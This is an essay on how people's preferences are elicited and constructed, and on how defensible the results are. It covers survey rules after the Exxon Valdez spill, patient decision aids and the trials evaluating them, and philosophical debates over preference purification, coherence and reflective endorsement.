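How much a pass should count depends on how easily someone without a settled value could pass. Suppose half the people in a survey have a settled value for a wetland and half make one up on the spot. If 95% of people with settled values pass a check, and 90% of the others do too, someone who passes has only a 51% chance of having a settled value. A failure is more informative here, since two-thirds of those who fail have made up their value. But the other third have a settled value, so a failure doesn't prove that someone has none.

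An analyst can make the test stricter by giving randomly chosen groups different starting figures or question orders. If the groups still give similar answers, these differences probably have little influence on the average. Similar answers don't show whether a particular person's answer is sound, and other features of the procedure could push every group in the same direction.

Passing a consistency check gives the analyst grounds to rule out particular faults. If the tenant offers suitably different sums for five minutes and for ten, she has probably noticed the difference in time. If her weights and prices agree, the additive model can represent both without contradiction. Neither result shows that she has considered everything she cares about, or that she would have named the same sums after a different first question.

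When a check fails, the analyst can infer that at least one assumption behind it is wrong. The tenant may have misunderstood a question or given a noisy answer, her values may have changed, or she may reject the rule. The two questions may also differ in meaning. Asking her to explain the conflict can help distinguish these possibilities, but pressing her until the figures match would make the next check less informative. If she learns that her weights imply €200 and then gives €200 as her direct answer, she may have changed her mind or just copied the number.

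## Have codes of this kind improved decisions in practice?

Consistency checks only compare a person's answers with each other. To find out whether a building code works, researchers have to apply its rules to a decision and see what changes. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports the most direct attempt to do this with the 1999 code. Anderson and Clemen worked with two managers of oyster habitats.

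### Training the person or changing the screen

An analyst's questions are often as unfamiliar to people as the decision itself. Anderson and Clemen therefore used a procedure with three steps:

1. In training, people receive a set of values and apply them to tasks unrelated to the decision. For example, an analyst might tell a manager to treat an hour of travel as worth $20 and ask her which of two trips is better. She can learn how tradeoffs work without having to decide what she wants, and the analyst can tell whether she got it right.
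2. In practice, people carry out the same kinds of task for a decision they know well.
3. In application, they turn to the real problem.

The aim was to prevent the prominence effect, the extra weight people give the more important attribute when they choose. The managers' weights appeared free of it.

Two people are enough to show that the procedure can be carried out and can produce weights without this fault, but not how often it does so. If half of all trained people still gave weights with the fault, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of two managers did. These managers might also have avoided it without training, since their work may have taught them to weigh one goal against another. Better weights are only a step towards a better decision about oysters, and the quality of that decision is harder to measure.

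Johnson and colleagues designed the Distribution Builder, a computer program, to improve the way people saving for retirement see their decision. The screen has 41 rows, for retirement incomes from 0% to 200% of the user's former income. The user arranges 100 markers in these rows, and each marker stands for a 1% chance, so three markers in the 65% row mean a 3% chance of retiring on 65% of one's former income. A meter uses real market returns to calculate what the arrangement would cost, and the program rejects any arrangement that exceeds the user's budget. Moving those three markers to a higher row may therefore require moving others to lower rows.

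The program follows three principles. People reason better about odds shown as counts, such as 2 in 1,000, than as decimals, such as .002, so the program uses markers. People may also understand odds better by experiencing chance outcomes than by reading about them, so a training session draws incomes at random from the user's own arrangement. Finally, people make inconsistent choices when they consider risks one at a time. A habit with a 1% yearly risk of death may not sound alarming, but over 30 years the risk is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The meter keeps all the outcomes in view together, because moving any marker changes the total cost. It should also help with the myopic decision frame, because the budget limit applies from the start.

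In a 2004 online study, Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe collected the arrangements people preferred. The study shows that people can express preferences in this form, but it does not show that they save more wisely afterwards. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know many ways to change people's choices but much less about which ones lead to more satisfying choices. They hoped someone would adapt the program for patients, with side effects in the rows instead of incomes.

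### Rules for environmental surveys

Environmental economists have had written rules for surveys since the 1980s. The best-known set followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Consultants for Exxon had compiled evidence that contingent valuation could not reliably measure what a place is worth to people who never use it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency responsible for assessing the damage, responded by appointing a panel of experts. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, gave these main rules:

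- Interview a random sample of the population, preferably face to face.
- Ask people to vote for or against a programme at a stated cost, let them decline to answer, and ask why they voted as they did.
- Ask what people would pay, even where compensation would be the correct measure.
- Describe the programme accurately, and check that people understood and accepted the description.
- Remind people of undamaged places that could serve as substitutes and of other things they could buy.
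- When a design choice is unclear, take the option that tends to produce a lower value.

The panel put the burden of proof on whoever designs the survey. It would call the findings unreliable if many people failed to respond, misunderstood the task, or could not explain their votes in terms of the programme's cost or value, or if the answers were not sensitive enough to the amount of damage. In one study by Desvousges and colleagues, people would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. The panel noted a possible explanation. The survey had described the smallest number as "much less than 1%" of all the birds and the largest as "about 2%", which may have sounded much the same.

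Some of these rules do more to protect a company from an inflated bill than to help people construct a preference. The panel accepted that compensation is the right measure for damage that has already happened, but it recommended willingness to pay because that gives lower figures. A survey could follow this rule and still fail Gregory and colleagues' criterion that researchers should ask the right question.

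The panel suggested that, where possible, both sides in a lawsuit approve the critical features of a survey before anyone runs it, with an arbitrator or an experiment settling disagreements. This would provide the outside inspection that elicitation usually lacks, because neither side could see the answers and then choose the practice question or wording that suited it.

It is hard to test whether following the rules makes a survey more accurate. Arrow and colleagues wrote that the value people place on somewhere they never visit cannot be checked against an outside standard, because it leaves no trace in their behaviour. The closest researchers can get is to compare survey answers with what people do when given a real chance to pay. In a study of two Montana rivers, one group was asked whether they would contribute to maintaining the flow of water, and another was asked for real contributions.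 More people said they would contribute than actually did, although the amounts were similar. A survey about strawberries overestimated how many people would buy at each price, by up to 50%.

These comparisons suggest that surveys overstate what people would pay, but they don't show how much the rules help. A test would need to randomly assign people to surveys that do or don't follow a rule, then compare both sets of answers with real payments. The panel called for experiments comparing the best surveys with real purchases. It concluded that surveys following its guidelines were reliable enough to be the starting point for a court's assessment of damages, and left the final figure to judges and juries.

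By 2017, Johnston and colleagues could draw on more than two decades of further research. They thought voting on a programme was still a good format, and that researchers had largely shown that survey answers can vary with the amount of a good. The rule about face-to-face interviews had never caught on, and it predated internet surveys. Like Carson, Groves and Machina, they put more weight on whether a question gives people a reason to answer honestly. They also criticised other guides for accepting open-ended questions about willingness to pay.

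Their own recommendations require a survey to explain the present situation, the proposed change and how it would come about. Researchers should collect evidence that people understand and believe all three. For most topics, they should hold at least four to six focus groups before the survey and, where feasible, run a pilot study. They should also record what they learned and how they changed the design, so that others can judge those decisions. A survey guide from the marine research project MARBEFES (2026) still refers readers to this guidance.

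The evidence for the revised rules comes partly from economic theory and partly from tests such as sensitivity to amount. A survey that passes those tests improves on the bird survey, but arbitrary values can pass them too, as the noise experiments showed. Johnston and colleagues complained that many reviewers still judged surveys mainly by the 1993 list, which encouraged researchers to follow some rules that no longer made sense.

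### Decision aids for patients

Medicine is a better place to test a code because researchers can assign patients at random to different procedures. Many trials have tested patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options and help people work out what matters to them.

Developers of these aids can follow the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), which cover such things as presenting the odds clearly, treating the options evenly and disclosing conflicts of interest. The standards also require a way for patients to clarify and express their values. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) updated the evidence behind this requirement and distinguished two ways to meet it. An implicit method describes the outcomes in enough detail for patients to imagine them. An explicit method gives patients something to do, such as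 rating each outcome, listing pros and cons, or talking through their values with someone.

The evidence on decision aids as a whole is extensive. The latest review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions, and compares the aids with usual care:

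| Outcome | Difference with a decision aid | Trials | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of the risks | 94% more likely | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 | High |
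| Informed choice that matches one's values | 75% more likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | High |

These are good results, and consultations were only 1.5 minutes longer on average when clinicians used an aid during them. But an aid combines facts, odds and a values exercise, so the results can't show how much the exercise contributed. A patient who learns that an operation often causes incontinence may make a better choice without any help in weighing her values. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of patient decision aids* (2021) found better outcomes among socially disadvantaged groups but could not determine which features of the aids were responsible.

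Witteman and colleagues isolated the effect of the exercise by comparing explicit methods with implicit ones or none. They found randomised trials of 43 methods, of which 11 provided usable data on whether choices matched values. With an explicit method, about four fewer people in every 100 made a choice that conflicted with the values they had stated. Across 14 trials, explicit methods also reduced decisional conflict by 0.2 of a standard deviation. Decisional conflict is how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported people feel about a decision. If the scores are normally distributed, an average person who used an explicit method felt less conflict than about 58% of those who did not.

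These effects are small but clearer than before. *Clarifying Values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013) covered only 13 trials, with mixed results. Even in the newer review, studies of fairly similar people making hypothetical decisions strongly influenced the main findings. Exercises can also do harm. In one trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, structured discussion improved communication about future care but increased distress.

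The average effects also don't show the gap between the standards and how they are applied. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, randomly sampled 20 aids from the approved IPDAS list. Twelve left out part of the decision, for example by grouping several alternatives under the single option of not taking a treatment. Six contained ambiguous wording. An aid can therefore include the values exercise that the standards require but apply it to an incomplete set of options.

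Clinicians may then skip the exercise. *Peering into the black box* examined recordings of consultations from several trials and found that clinicians carried out 58% of the steps that the aids called for. They asked about patients' values in 89% of consultations in a trial of an aid for choosing diabetes drugs, but in none in a trial of an aid for heart attack patients. Weak results in a trial where clinicians never asked would be little evidence about the rule itself.

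### When patients cannot use the exercise

Some patients find a structured exercise harder than the decision it is meant to help with. *Development of a patient decision aid* (Junn, Shukla and colleagues, 2020) describes an aid for very old or frail people with a slow-growing skin cancer that rarely spreads. Someone with only a few years to live may reasonably choose to leave it untreated. The first version of the aid asked patients to rank the importance of statements such as "I want to avoid surgery". They found this confusing and struggled to connect the statements with treatments.

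The team replaced the ranking with short stories about imaginary patients who explained why they had chosen each treatment. Patients and doctors preferred the stories. This feedback came from interviews, so it can't show whether the stories led to better choices, and a sympathetic character might persuade people for reasons that have little to do with the treatment. Junn and colleagues marked the final aid as meeting the IPDAS requirement for clarifying values. The requirement is broad enough to cover both a ranking exercise and a set of stories, although the two involve very different tasks for a patient.

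Ratings are easier to give than rankings, but they let people avoid the tradeoff. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* describes a survey of about 800 patients in family practices. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Near the end of life, people may have to give up some of one to get more of the other, and the ratings don't show which they would choose. The ratings also had little connection with the treatments the patients said they wanted. This supports the building code's preference for questions that compare specific changes, such as those used for swing weights.

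Some people welcome such questions. Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, had 123 people try five methods for an imaginary severe illness. In their favourite method, people repeatedly compared two treatments that differed in two attributes, such as a more effective monthly infusion and a less effective daily pill, and said which was better. On a five-point scale, they gave it 4.0 for letting them express their preference. Dividing 100 points among the attributes was simpler but scored only 3.3. Most volunteers were highly educated, and all but one used a computer or smartphone every day, so they may tell us little about the patients who struggled with the ranking. The ratings also measure how much people liked a method, which may differ from how well it worked.

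It is hard to predict who will benefit. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (2024), Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues asked 282 people who had had other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and targeted radiotherapy for early lung cancer. One group only read about the treatments, a second also ranked six attributes, and a third did a conjoint exercise. In that exercise, people compared 12 pairs of treatment descriptions, and a computer inferred from their answers how much each attribute mattered to them. Neither exercise reduced decisional conflict overall or made people feel clearer about their values. In an exploratory analysis, the conjoint exercise seemed to help people who thought they were bad with numbers and to make things worse for those who thought they were good with them.

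### The tool as its own yardstick

The conjoint exercise appeared to improve one outcome, the match between values and choice, but the way Yılmaz and colleagues measured that match makes the result hard to interpret. They checked whether each person preferred the treatment favoured by the attribute most important to that person. For people who did the conjoint exercise, they identified this attribute from the exercise's output. For everyone else, they used the ranking, which the group without an exercise completed at the end of the study. The groups therefore differed both in the help they received and in how the researchers measured their values. Yılmaz and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and advised caution about it.

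The exercise also moved people's average treatment preference by more than one point on a 0-to-10 scale. If an exercise changes both people's stated values and their choices, the two may agree without either better reflecting what people care about.

Even a tool that produces meaningless values can improve the match. Suppose a program gives patients random weights, and half of them would choose the treatment those weights favour anyway. The program then shows everyone the favoured treatment, and one in five patients simply accepts it. The share whose choice matches their weights rises to:

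0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

The match has risen from 50% to 60%, although the weights contain no information about the patients. This increase of 10 percentage points is more than twice the average improvement of four points in the review by Witteman and colleagues.

In a review by Witteman and colleagues, the methods with the best match were forms of decision analysis that calculate how well each option fits a patient's stated values. The review noted that these methods may have done better because what they do is similar to what the researchers measure. In experiments with an imaginary choice between two operations for colon cancer, rating scales alone did not improve the match, but methods that used people's answers to calculate the fit did. Asking people to divide a budget of points among the attributes also improved the match, so the calculated result probably does not fully explain the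 improvement.

A patient can also score a perfect match with an incomplete set of values if a tool's fixed list of attributes leaves out the one she cares about most. Researchers measure the match in many ways, and *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, a paper on one computer aid, points out that no standard method exists.

Trials could reduce the circularity by measuring everyone's values with the same method, one that no group had used as an aid. An interviewer who did not know each patient's group could do this some weeks later. This would be fairer, but the interview would still help to construct the values it was meant to measure. Interviewing patients before they used the aid would not solve the problem, because the interview might help them clarify their values.

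Other outcomes don't depend on the values that the tool elicited. Researchers can compare a patient's knowledge and perception of risk with the medical evidence, and both improve a great deal with decision aids, but neither measure shows that she has weighed the facts well. Decisional conflict is also independent of the elicited values because a separate questionnaire measures it, but a patient can report little conflict without having considered everything important. A good exercise might even increase conflict by making her notice a difficult tradeoff.

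Patients' behaviour is more informative. Witteman and colleagues include a 2002 trial by Kennedy and colleagues, in which 894 women chose a treatment for heavy periods. Information alone did not affect their choices, but a conversation about their values led to less use of a more invasive treatment, greater satisfaction, lower costs and slight improvements in self-reported health. The researchers could measure the change in treatment choices without using the women's stated values, though fewer operations are not better for every patient.

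Regret is another independent outcome, though luck affects it. A patient may regret a sensible operation because it went badly. Across a large trial, luck should affect both groups about equally. The Cochrane review found no clear difference in regret, but timing may matter, since one trial in the review by Witteman and colleagues found less regret only after a year.

Whether a programme appears to improve decisions can depend on which outcome is measured. *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making* reports a trial of a programme for people considering an implanted heart pump. Patients in the programme knew more than those who received the usual care, and their choices matched their values better, but their decisional conflict, regret and quality of life did not differ significantly.

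Some of the most useful outcomes test the reason for a choice. If a patient chooses a drug over surgery so that she can keep working, researchers can ask a year later whether she still takes the drug and whether she still works. According to NZ Doctor's summary of the Cochrane review, the evidence on whether patients keep to their chosen option is inadequate. None of the 209 trials measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences.

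## What would make a constructed preference defensible?

Trials of decision aids often measure whether a patient's choice matches her values, but we also need a standard for judging the values themselves. If she had no preference between two treatments before her interview, that standard can't be accuracy, because there was no earlier preference for her answer to match.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment that shows the difficulty. Students who received a coffee mug and then said at which prices they would sell it gave it a median value of $7.12. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money gave it a median value of $3.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so it is hard to see a good reason for the gap. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

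Accuracy still matters where people do have a settled preference. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on consumer research, argues that inherent preferences are common and that the field may have overemphasized construction. Some mistakes can also be identified without any theory of preference. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and a household picks the more expensive tariff, it has almost certainly made a mistake. The harder cases are choices between things that differ in kind, such as a longer life and a more comfortable one.

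For these cases, Gregory and colleagues wanted values that were "defensible". That could mean that the person reached the preference by a sound process, that it fits her other preferences, or that it rests on correct information. It could also mean that she endorses it on reflection, that she is satisfied later, or that she can justify it to others.

### Process and coherence

A raffle has no correct winner before the draw, and the winner deserves the prize only because the draw was fair. An elicitation procedure might give a preference its authority in a similar way. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue that constructing a preference is a fault only when people do it unreasonably.

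The effect of context on preferences has been compared with its effect on vision. In a well-known illusion, two drawn tabletops have the same size and shape on the page, but one looks longer and thinner. The drawing contains depth cues, and a real table that produced that image probably would be longer. One man, who lost his sight at three and regained it forty years later, sees the tabletops as equal because he has trouble reading pictures in three dimensions. Being immune to context can thus be a sign that something is wrong.

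To call one way of building a preference better than another, an analyst already needs some idea of a better result, because a preference can't be checked independently the way a table's length can. For example, the rule that people should list their objectives first rests partly on the finding that they later rate the objectives they forgot as important, so it relies on their judgement on reflection. A raffle avoids this problem because nobody expects it to find the most deserving winner, but a patient wants more from an interview than a fair procedure.

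An analyst can test whether preferences are coherent without any view about what people should want. Coherence also matters in practice, since a doctor can't act for a patient who prefers surgery to drugs and drugs to surgery. But many sets of preferences are coherent, including those that people build on an arbitrary first price, as in the experiments with unpleasant noise.

A coherence test can also penalise people for learning something. McKenzie and colleagues report that when people read that policymakers had made organ donation the default, they were more likely to infer that the policymakers thought donating was a good idea. The inference was reasonable, because when other people imagined setting the policy, those who were willing to donate were much more likely to choose that default. Someone who leans towards donating under one default and against it under the other may therefore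 be treating the default as advice.

McKenzie and colleagues propose a dynamic test of coherence, which checks whether people's preferences change between contexts in the way their changed beliefs would justify. This is fairer than requiring the same answer in every context, but harder to apply, because the analyst has to find out what people inferred as well as what they chose.

### Information, reflection and hindsight

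A patient may choose an operation because she believes it will cure her, when it can only relieve her pain. Following that preference might not give her anything she wants. This is a strong argument for requiring correct information, but it is less clear how much to require. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones. People can form informed preferences from accurate information and careful judgement. Their ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited mental ability.

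Infante and colleagues test the ideal version with an imaginary character called SuperReasoner, who has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. Otherwise he is like Joe, an ordinary man who takes cream cake or fruit at a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts don't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more, he will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues argue that he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Full information could therefore correct Joe's errors and still leave him without a preference between cake and fruit.

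Fumagalli also cites the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that a self with radically different capacities is a different individual, who can't judge the original person's welfare. Fumagalli defends only informed preferences, and lets the amount of information they require vary with the person and the choice. That is more realistic, but somebody has to decide how much information is enough.

A constructed preference seems defensible if the person still stands by it after examining it and how she reached it. An outsider then needs a good reason to object. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of a man who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to the man than sweets.

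Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply that Joe's verdict depends on where he gives it. Looking at his waistline in a mirror, he regrets the cake. Hungry in the cafeteria, he might regret not bringing enough money to buy it. Asking him which setting shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on the setting. An analyst's office is another such setting, and people there may give extra weight to whatever the analyst has just mentioned. Endorsement means more if the person gives it in several settings, including the one where she will have to act.

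Later satisfaction has the advantage of coming from someone who has lived with the choice. A patient who has spent a year on a drug understands its side effects better than she did in the interview. But the procedure may have produced her satisfaction along with her preference. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a passage about people who had no preference until a nudge gave them one, and who are happy and possibly grateful afterwards. If people steered towards surgery are glad they had it, and people steered towards the drug are equally glad they took it, their satisfaction supports both choices and can't show which way to steer the next patient.

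The same difficulty affects whole societies. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that institutions may shape both people's lives and the aspirations by which they judge them. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) notes that prominent economists consider changing preferences an especially pressing problem for large-scale interventions.

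Satisfaction also leaves out some of what people care about. *Behavioral welfare economics* raises this objection against any purely hedonic account of welfare. A woman who gives up a good job to nurse her dying father may be less happy for years and still think she chose well.

### Reasons that other people can accept

When a preference will cost other people money, they have a claim to hear the reasons for it. A company facing a $12 million bill for a polluted lake can fairly ask which harms the figure covers and how the groups weighted them. If the answer is that residents wanted to punish the company, a court assessing damages should reject that reason. Requiring reasons exposes considerations that have no place in the decision.

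The same requirement is much less attractive in private life. A patient who refuses an operation because she dreads being unconscious doesn't owe her neighbours an argument. If she has to give one, she may choose the treatment that is easiest to defend. Acceptance also depends on the audience, since a court may accept a reason that the people who fish in the lake would not.

This suggests that the grounds should carry different weight in different uses. Correct information matters in all of them. When a patient is choosing her own treatment, her reflective endorsement should usually count for more than whether others accept her reasons. When the decision is about a lake that many people share, a private endorsement can't be enough.

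### A case where coherence and reflection disagree

Maurice Allais devised two choices that many people answer in a way that breaks expected utility theory. Leonard Savage, who helped to found the modern version of that theory, was one of them. In the first choice, he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and in the second, Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Savage then rewrote the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

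| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so the theory tells him to ignore them. What remains is identical in both choices. Write u for the utility of a prize, in millions of dollars. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 implies:

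0.11 × u(0.5) > 0.10 × u(2.5) + 0.01 × u(0)

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 implies the reverse. Savage decided he had made an error and switched to Gamble 3, although he still felt drawn to his first answers.

Suppose another person studies the same table and keeps both of her original preferences. She says that Gamble 1 makes her rich for certain, and that giving up certainty matters more to her than moving from an 11% chance to a 10% chance. Under expected utility theory, her preferences are incoherent. But she has correct information, understands the rule she is breaking and endorses her choices. If she is choosing for herself, it is hard to see what she would gain by giving up either preference. A trustee who has to invest for her using a model based on expected utility would have a practical reason to ask her to revise one, but only because the model can't represent both.

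Coherence would not determine which one she should revise either. Infante and colleagues point out that Savage imagined a third choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He felt more confident about that one, so he used it to decide which of his original choices to revise. Someone who felt surest about choosing Gamble 4 could have changed the first choice instead and been just as consistent.

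### Careful answers and the rest of the public

Schwarz's two-page commentary on the 1999 code is called *Defensible Preferences and the Public*. A preference can be defensible without being one the public holds. Suppose an agency picks 60 residents of a town at random and asks whether the town should pay to clean up its lake. At first, 24 of them (40%) say yes. After they spend two days questioning experts, listing objectives and weighing attributes, 42 (70%) say yes.

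Random selection made these people resemble the town when they arrived, but the better the procedure works, the less they may have in common with neighbours who spent the weekend at home. The agency now estimates that about 40% of the town would vote for the clean-up tomorrow, and that perhaps 70% would if everyone went through the same two days. Because only 60 people took part, each estimate could easily be off by 12 percentage points.

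Presenting the 70% as public opinion would be misleading, because most of the people who will pay never changed their minds. But the 40% isn't neutral either, since it partly measures a mistake if many residents wrongly believe that the water is safe. Under the earlier distinction between design and prediction, a forecast of the vote should use the 40%, while advice on what the town has reason to do can draw on the 70%.

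Gregory, who wrote the other commentary, had proposed groups that are even less representative of the public, because the analyst chooses the members based on their interests.

An agency could test whether careful answers carry over to the wider public by briefly presenting the reasons that changed people's minds to a large new random sample. If support rises there too, those reasons persuade people who haven't spent a weekend with the analyst. If it doesn't, the 70% may depend on long study, or on something about the group, such as a wish to agree.

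### Attitudes expressed in dollars

All of this assumes that a careful enough procedure can produce a sum of money worth defending. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, the paper with the experiment on the fraud and the faulty safety cap, doubt it. They think that when people say what they would pay for a public good, they are expressing an attitude, which at its core is how strongly they like or dislike something. Any such response X has three parts:

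X = A + S + e

A is the feeling that all responses to the same thing share, S is whatever is specific to the type of question, and e is error. If A is by far the largest part of a response, very different questions should produce much the same ranking.

Kahneman and Ritov asked 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum to evaluate some of 37 public problems. Each visitor used only one of four measures: willingness to pay, political support, the problem's importance, or expected satisfaction from contributing. The ranking of problems by average willingness to pay correlated at 0.76 to 0.84 with the rankings from the other three measures. Repeating the same measure would have given correlations of about 0.85 to 0.90, so asking for money produced nearly the same ranking as asking about importance.

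Dollar answers were a much noisier way to get that ranking. Differences between the problems explained 4% of the variation in dollar answers, compared with 8% to 16% for the ratings. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to asking people to rate the loudness of sounds without telling them what number to give the first one. One person might answer 5, 10 and 20 and another 50, 100 and 200 for the same sounds. When the researchers kept only the order of each person's dollar answers, the share of variation explained by the problems rose to 23%.

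People also tend to base their attitudes on a typical example. People who read about birds drowning in oil ponds probably picture one exhausted bird with soaked feathers, and that image is the same however many birds there are. This would explain why people in the bird survey offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

Kahneman and colleagues attribute the higher values that yes-or-no questions produce to anchoring, whereas Carson, Groves and Machina had attributed them to incentives. Green and colleagues (1998) found a similar gap when they asked about quantities such as the height of the tallest redwood in California, where nobody has a reason to answer strategically. Asking whether the tree is taller than a given figure makes that figure an anchor, and high anchors pull answers up more than low ones pull them down. On average, yes-or-no questions gave estimates 2.97 times as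 high as open questions did for facts, and 4.13 times as high for willingness to pay. A second method of calculation gave ratios of 2.14 and 2.22. Incentives may still play some part in real surveys, but the gap doesn't prove that they do.

If Kahneman and colleagues are right, the anomalies in dollar answers come from how people evaluate things in general, so better wording and more reminders will not make those answers a measure of economic value. They think a survey can at most predict a referendum with exactly the same framing and context. For punitive damages, they suggest that jurors say in words how severe the punishment should be and leave the judge to turn that into a dollar amount.

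This is a serious objection to the rules for surveys that ask for a single sum, but it counts much less against the 1993 method, because Gregory and colleagues had already moved the conversion to dollars to the end and based it on known prices. As Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence comes only from hypothetical questions about public issues, so it doesn't show that a patient can't compare two treatments.

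One of their findings should still worry anyone who adds up attributes. In unpublished research, people considered population declines of various sizes in more and less popular species. When they saw several sizes, their answers rose with the size of the decline, but by about the same amount for every species. A larger decline should matter more for a species they care about more. An analyst who scores "popularity of the species" and "size of the decline" separately and adds the results would build this error into the model. The analyst should multiply the scores, or score each combination as a whole.

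### Looking for a rational person inside

Many behavioural economists respond to inconsistent choices by trying to work out what the person would have chosen without errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control. Hausman calls this preference purification. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict each other. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed fitting the answers with a psychological model in which people overweight some probabilities and give losses more weight than gains. The doctor would then remove those two effects and act on the preferences that remain.

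Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain why Joe's choice depends on the display by what draws his attention, and calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to that explanation. It is also unclear what mistake the patient made. People who are told in a survey that an outcome has a 1% chance don't believe the chance is 5%, even if they choose as though it were.

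Payne and colleagues compared measuring preferences to architecture because they did not expect people to have fully formed values already, so their building code doesn't depend on there being an inner rational agent. Infante and colleagues also exempt from their critique models used for what they call regularisation. An economist may tidy up inconsistent data to fit a model, as one might assign a single address to a person with two homes, without claiming to have found the truth about that person.

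But the exemption doesn't fully cover the code, because it applies only to those who don't claim to correct errors or help people choose better. The code has a list of faults, and its purpose in design is to help people build better values, so it needs a standard for what counts as a fault. This is easy to provide if a patient has misread a risk, or has left out an objective she recognises as soon as someone mentions it. It is harder for the prominence effect, where choosing and matching give different weights to lives and money. An analyst who calls the choice distorted and the matching answer correct is favouring one setting over another, just as Hausman favoured Joe at the mirror.

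### Replies to the critique

Fumagalli answers that a theory can require preferences to be informed and consistent without assuming anything about how the mind produces them. A doctor can check whether a patient knows the risks and whether her preferences are transitive, and neither check involves an inner agent. Fumagalli adds that people who satisfy such preferences tend to do better by their own goals than people who act on misinformation or intransitive preferences.

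Bernheim and Rangel's version of this approach accepts that some options can't be ranked. It ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Joe takes cake or fruit depending on the display, but never takes a stale sandwich when either is available. The method then ranks cake and fruit above the sandwich and leaves them unranked against each other. Economists can also set aside choices people made because they misunderstood the options. The resulting ranking is incomplete, but it doesn't attribute to Joe a preference he may not have.

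Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also thinks that purified preferences could be the ones a person ought to have, given her desires and commitments, rather than ones she already has. But Thoma argues that purification fails when those desires are vague. Suppose a tenant can't decide between two flats with the same rent. One is small, tasteful and close to work, and the other is large, tacky and close to nature. Even if rationality requires her to form a definite attitude to them, it doesn't follow that a particular attitude is already right for her. Until she settles the question, there may be no fact about which flat serves her interests better.

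These replies show that an analyst can criticise a preference without inventing a perfect chooser inside the person, but removing the faults may not always leave exactly one preference.

### Who may set the rules?

The code's rules depend on value judgements. Scoring attributes separately assumes that trading wildlife against jobs is acceptable, a trade some people find repugnant. Asking about other programmes first gives more weight to thrift. Even the requirement that answers agree across contexts is contested. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, approaches differ mainly in which of two principles they adopt. One is normative context-independence, roughly the idea that what is good for a person shouldn't vary with how the choice is presented. The other is consumer sovereignty, the idea that people's own choices should have the final say.

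Letting each person choose the rules for her own interview leads to a regress, even though it seems fair. She may also construct her preference between two procedures when someone asks, so it may depend on how they ask. A further procedure for choosing the procedure would have the same problem.

In practice, the regress matters only when the choice of procedure changes the result. If a patient prefers the drug after both a ranking exercise and a long conversation, she needn't decide which method has more authority. If the results differ, someone who answers for the consequences should decide between them. For her own treatment, that is the patient. For a shared lake, a court or an elected body has a better claim to decide than the analyst, and it should fix the rules before anyone knows which side they favour. This makes it harder to choose rules for the sake of a result, though it doesn't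 make them neutral.

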